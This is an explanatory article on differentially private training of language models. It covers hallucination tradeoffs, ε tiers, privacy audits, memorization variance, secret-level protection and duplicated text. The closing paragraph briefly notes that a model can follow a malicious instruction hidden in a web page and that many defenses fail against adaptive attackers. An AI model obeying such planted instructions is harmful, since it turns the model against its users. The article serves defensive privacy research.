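*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that a private model tends to make up false facts in place of rare ones it has not learned, rather than leave them out. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science that Wikipedia's editors created after GPT-J's pretraining data ended in 2020. The researchers then had the model write an article from each title, and used another language model to break the result into separate claims and check them against the original.

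On the AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after fine-tuning without DP, 33.8% with an ε of 16, and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The original GPT-J scored 32.9%, so at an ε of 8 the model gained no accuracy from the new articles. The differences were smaller on the science topics, where 56.1% of claims were correct without DP and about 53.5% at either ε, probably because GPT-J had already seen related material. Fine-tuning with DP did not noticeably damage what the model had learned in pretraining.

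Five graduate students also rated claims about 30 of the AI topics. On the topics where both models did fairly well, the source article supported 54% of the claims from the model without DP and 32% of those from the model with an ε of 16. The automatic checker often disagreed with the students about individual claims, but both found more false or unsupported statements with DP.

Private pretraining had a larger effect. VaultGemma was right in 43.2% of its claims on the AI topics and 39.5% on science, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which is larger but was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma, scored 49.4% and 50.3%. On science, VaultGemma did about as well as the largest GPT-2 model, which dates from 2019, before any of the articles existed.

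Part of the cause may be the noise. The researchers found that DP fine-tuning spreads probability over more possible next words, which gives wrong ones a better chance. Another cause is that a privately trained model learns a fact only if the fact appears often enough in its data. In a test with invented facts, a pretrained GPT-2 with ordinary training learned those that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with an ε of 13 or less it learned none even at that frequency. These thresholds are specific to a small experiment. VaultGemma has a much stronger guarantee and still answers some trivia questions, because its training data and batches are very large.

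Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, as it is for patients with rare conditions. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". This is desirable for Peter W.'s phone number but not for a useful medical fact. Inventing an answer is a separate problem, which developers may be able to reduce by training models to express uncertainty. Ramesh and colleagues expect this would help without removing the risk, but they did not test it.

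## How much protection is enough, and what does the guarantee leave out?

Because privacy reduces accuracy, developers want to know how large an ε they can accept, but researchers have not agreed on an answer. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide that Thakurta co-wrote, divides ε values into three tiers and recommends the lowest practical one.

| ε | Strength of the guarantee | Most that one person's data can multiply a probability (ignoring δ) | Comment |
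|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Strong | 2.7 | Often makes large models much less accurate |
| Up to 10 | Reasonable for many uses | About 22,000 | The usual goal in machine learning |
| Above 10 | Weak or none | More than 22,000 | Needs other evidence, such as a privacy audit |

The tiers apply when the privacy unit is a person, or when each person contributes only one example. VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to a sequence of text, so it does not automatically belong in the middle tier. Apple has used ε values from 2 to 16 to collect data from its devices, but each value covers only one day of a user's data, so the limit for a whole month is far weaker.

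The lowest tier is often unattainable. When the guide came out, the best private image model trained only on ImageNet classified 32.4% of pictures correctly, even with an ε of 8, compared with 76.8% for the same model without privacy.

### The case for a weak guarantee

Ponomareva and colleagues acknowledge that an ε of about 10 "might seem dubious". They defend it partly by arguing that the definition of differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every other record and attempts only membership inference, which is much easier than extraction. With an ε of 10, an attacker trying to extract a random 20-digit number would succeed with probability at most about 2 in 10¹⁶, plus δ.

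In experiments, DP training has reduced memorization somewhat even when ε was too large for the theorem to guarantee meaningful protection. In *The Secret Sharer*, a model trained with an ε of one billion memorized much less than an ordinary one. In a later experiment on large language models, an ε of 320 made extraction 15 times less successful. Critics call such guarantees "DP in the name only". They point out that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, sometimes protects as well as DP with a large ε and takes less computation. Clipping gradients without adding noise also weakens many known attacks.

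Ponomareva and colleagues reply that any finite ε gives developers a number they can work to reduce, while dropout does not. This is a good reason to start using DP, but it does not show that a model with an ε of 300 is safe to release. Developers have to judge that by testing the model with attacks.

### What privacy audits have found

A proof gives an upper limit on leakage, and a successful attack gives a lower one. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, which Thakurta co-wrote, measured the distance between the two. In their audits, an attacker chooses two datasets that differ in one example. The trainer picks one of them at random and trains a model on it with DP, and the attacker guesses which one it was. Over many trials, let TP be the fraction of models trained with the example that the attacker identifies correctly, and FP the fraction of the other models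 that the attacker wrongly says included it. The definition of DP requires TP ≤ e^ε · FP + δ, so the true ε must be at least

ln((TP − δ)/FP).

The most realistic attacker could only send queries to the finished model. Against a CIFAR-10 image model with a proven ε of 4, this attacker had a TP of 1.7% and an FP of 0.2%, which by the formula suggests an ε of about 2.1. But these rates came from very few successes, and after allowing for chance, the researchers could establish an ε of only 0.31. Part of the gap between 0.31 and 4 is due to the limited number of trials. With 1,000 trials, even an attacker who guessed correctly every time could have established an ε of no more than 5.6.

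The researchers then gave the attacker more powers, including the ability to plant malicious examples, see every intermediate model, insert gradients directly and choose the rest of the dataset. With all these powers, the measured ε reached the proven one. A proof can therefore improve on the general guarantee for DP-SGD only by assuming that the attacker is limited in some way.

One natural assumption is that the attacker sees only the finished model, since few developers publish the intermediate ones. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, also with Thakurta, estimated how much this helps. They imagined a model simple enough that each example's gradient stays the same throughout training. The finished model then depends only on the sum of all the gradients and all the noise. If an example has a gradient of length 1 and enters each of T steps with probability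 q, it shifts this sum by the number of times it was drawn. The attacker has to distinguish

Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) from N(0, σ²T),

where N is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. For 128 steps with q = 1/128 and σ = 1, *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023), another paper that Thakurta co-wrote, calculates an ε of 0.29, compared with 0.81 when the attacker sees every step.

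Gradients in a neural network do change, so for real models the formula gives an estimate, not a guarantee. Steinke and colleagues compared it with audits of Gemma 2, which they fine-tuned on conversations, and of a CIFAR-10 model:

| Model | Batch size | Proven ε | Estimated ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
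| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |

Gemma 2's proven ε more than tripled with smaller batches, but its audited ε and performance hardly changed. Most of the increase seems to come from the method of proof, not extra leakage. The audited values could still be too low, because nobody knew how to design the most revealing test examples for a language model. The researchers used tokens that did not appear in the conversations and left better designs to others.

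They also constructed artificial cases in which the finished model stores the whole history of its training. In these cases the audit matched the proven ε, so hiding the intermediate models provided no extra privacy. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, conjectures that for nonconvex problems in general, including neural networks, hiding them improves the provable guarantee only slightly or not at all.

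A low audit result can also become obsolete. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges towards the Next Frontier in Privacy*, a workshop report with Thakurta among its 24 authors, give the example of models that return an answer without its probability. Withholding probabilities stops the many membership inference attacks that rely on them, but later attacks worked without them. Audits also have to be repeated when the data change, because deleting some people's records can make other people's easier to detect.

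### Models with the same epsilon can memorize differently

The proven ε may overstate leakage, and models with the same ε can also differ in how much they leak, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Privacy Variance*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 models on invented profiles of authors and GPT-2 models on emails from the energy company Enron. For each ε, they varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and adjusted the noise to keep the guarantee the same. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in performance.

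For the Llama-2 models, the secret was the genre in which each invented author wrote. At an ε of 8, some 7-billion-parameter models revealed more than 80% of the genres, while others revealed few. This does not violate DP, because the guarantee covered one example at a time and each genre appeared in several examples after the researchers used paraphrasing to make the dataset four times as large. A genre is also much easier to guess than a long number. But a developer who looked only at ε could not have told these models apart.

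Raising the batch size, the number of steps or the learning rate increased memorization, and the learning rate had the largest effect. The standard calculation of ε for DP-SGD uses only the noise multiplier, the sampling probability and the number of steps, so a developer can change the learning rate, and with it the amount of memorization, without changing ε. Guides to private training often recommend high values for all three settings because they improve performance. For a fixed amount of computation, large batches with fewer steps were safer than small batches with more steps.

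Hu and colleagues point out that a regulator who tests a model with an ε of 8 and finds that it reveals very little could not then approve every model with an ε of 8 or less. Audits would not solve the problem either, since the correlation between a model's audited ε and its memorization score was only −0.13. The audit measured differences in loss between examples inside and outside the training data, which poorly predicted whether the model would reveal a genre when asked.

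### Limiting the reconstruction of chosen secrets

If the main concern is that a model will reveal a secret, one could set a limit on that directly. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025), which Thakurta coauthored, does this for organizations that train models on their own data. Its example is a trading company that wants to give all its programmers a model trained on its code. The model should not reveal some teams' confidential trading algorithms to everyone else.

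They call DP "overambitious" here for three reasons. A hospital owes its patients strong protection because the data belong to them, but the trading company owns its code and can decide what risks to take. DP also normally protects all files equally, though a file containing a trading algorithm needs more protection than one that loads data from a disk. Finally, DP hides even whether a file was in the training data, but the company may not mind if employees know that a secret project exists, as long as they cannot reconstruct its contents.

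*Hush!* defines protection for each secret j with two probabilities, pⱼ and rⱼ. An attacker tries to pick the company's real data from several versions that differ only in that secret. If the attacker considers no version more likely than pⱼ before seeing the model, the chance of picking the right one after seeing it must be at most rⱼ. The definition treats the list of secrets, and which files contain them, as public, so it offers no protection against membership inference.

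To enforce the limit, Ganesh and colleagues use the same L as in the definition of zCDP, this time comparing two versions of the company's data. The limit holds if the average of L is never more than

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

For a secret that an attacker could guess once in ten billion tries (p = 10⁻¹⁰) and a limit of one in a thousand (r = 10⁻³), this comes to about 0.015. The rule is very cautious, since the exact calculation for plain Gaussian noise would allow an average of about 5.3. The researchers tried an exact method, but numerical errors made its results unusable, so their models probably received much more noise than they needed.

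Secrets that appear in many files cause another problem. Each appearance gives the model another chance to learn the secret, and the noise has to be large enough for the most exposed one. The researchers therefore give each file i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and choose the weights that solve

maximize Σ wᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢ over the files containing secret j ≤ c · bⱼ for every j.

Here bⱼ is the allowed average loss for secret j, and c controls how strictly the rule applies. DP-SGD then draws each file with a probability proportional to its weight. If a secret appears in 100 files and its limit c · bⱼ is 10, those files together count as ten files. A small c discards most of the data, while a large c keeps all of it but requires more noise.

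Companies do not publish their secrets, so the researchers used 100,000 uncommon words as stand-ins. They fine-tuned BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, on abstracts of scientific papers, and each word appeared in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. Weighting reduced the necessary noise by a factor of about 8 and the test loss by about 7.5%, compared with DP-SGD on all the abstracts. Without noise, discarding examples increased the loss by only about 0.04.

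Both methods had to meet the same limits on reconstruction, so the improvement comes from the weighting. The experiment does not measure how much a company would gain by giving up standard DP. To imitate a larger project, the researchers assumed in their privacy calculation ten times as much data and batches ten times as large as they used, so the small models they trained do not have the stated protection.

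A second experiment tested whether a little noise reduces memorization in pretraining. The researchers trained models of several sizes, based on the Gemma 2 design, on educational web pages. They gave each model the beginnings of training passages and checked whether its most probable continuations matched the originals. Small noise multipliers greatly reduced matches and barely affected performance. Some matches remained at noise multipliers of 0.01 and above, but most were predictable text, such as "6789" after "12345". For comparison, VaultGemma's noise multiplier was about 0.614. The test checked only the most probable continuation, so it could have missed passages that repeated sampling would reveal.

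The hardest task is finding the secrets. Hospital records usually come with a patient's name or number, but nothing in a company's code marks the lines that contain a trade secret. Ganesh and colleagues suggest looking at which teams can open a file, who has edited it and which other programs use it. They did not test these ideas, and they call identifying secrets an important open problem. This definition gives no guarantee for a secret that nobody lists.

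### When text appears more than once

Repetition also weakens ordinary DP. By the basic rule for groups, which Ganesh and *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* both give, an (ε, δ) guarantee for one example becomes

(kε, k · e^(kε) · δ)

for k examples together. According to *VaultGemma*, Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

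If an attacker could guess a secret one time in a million and the secret appears in one sequence, VaultGemma's ε of 2 limits the chance of success to about 7.4 in a million. The limit rises to about 55 in a million with two copies and about 400 with three. With seven copies, ε becomes 14 and δ becomes about 0.0009. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, the bound then exceeds 100% and no longer limits the attacker's chance of success.

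More exact accounting partly helps. Ganesh avoids the explosive growth in δ by calculating how many copies DP-SGD is likely to draw at each step, instead of applying the general rule to the final ε and δ. In one test with 2,000 steps, standard software using the general rule gave an infinite ε for nine or more copies, while Ganesh's method gave an ε for nine copies close to nine times that for one. But if δ stays the same, ε still grows at least in proportion to the number of copies, so seven copies would still mean an ε of 14 or more. A limit based on the full distribution of privacy loss could be stronger, as it was for Gboard's Spanish model. An attack may also fail even when the bound is too weak to guarantee anything, and Google's own test found no memorization in VaultGemma.

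Still, sequence-level DP guarantees little for widely copied text. Thousands of web pages may quote the same passage from a famous novel, and the model may learn it just as it learns any common phrase. Removing duplicates before training helps with exact copies, but much less with facts about a person that appear in different words in many places. For example, Jane Smith's diagnosis might be in an email to her employer, a relative's blog and a fundraising page. User-level DP would not necessarily help either, because it groups text by contributor and these three documents have different authors. To protect the diagnosis as a single unit, someone would first have to find all three documents and recognize that they are about her.

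### Harms outside the guarantee

DP also permits some inferences that people may consider invasive. Once a model has learned that smoking is linked to heart disease, anyone who knows that Jane Smith smokes can infer that her risk is higher, even if her record was never in the data. Cummings and colleagues note that DP was not designed to prevent such inferences, and that it does not determine who can see the raw data or whether people agreed to its use. DP also doesn't cover what a model receives after training, such as a private document that a user pastes into a conversation.

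DP does not make a model's answers harmless either. It limits the influence of each example, so prejudice or dangerous advice that is common in the training data can survive. For VaultGemma, Google separately filtered the data to reduce unsafe text. Factual errors also need their own tests. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately fine-tuned models often did better than ordinary ones on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, while making more false statements about the same topics.

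A model that never reveals its training data could still help someone carry out a crime, or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Thakurta co-authored a 2025 study that found many defenses for language models fail against attackers who adapt to them. Differential privacy holds against such attackers, but only when they are trying to learn about the training data.
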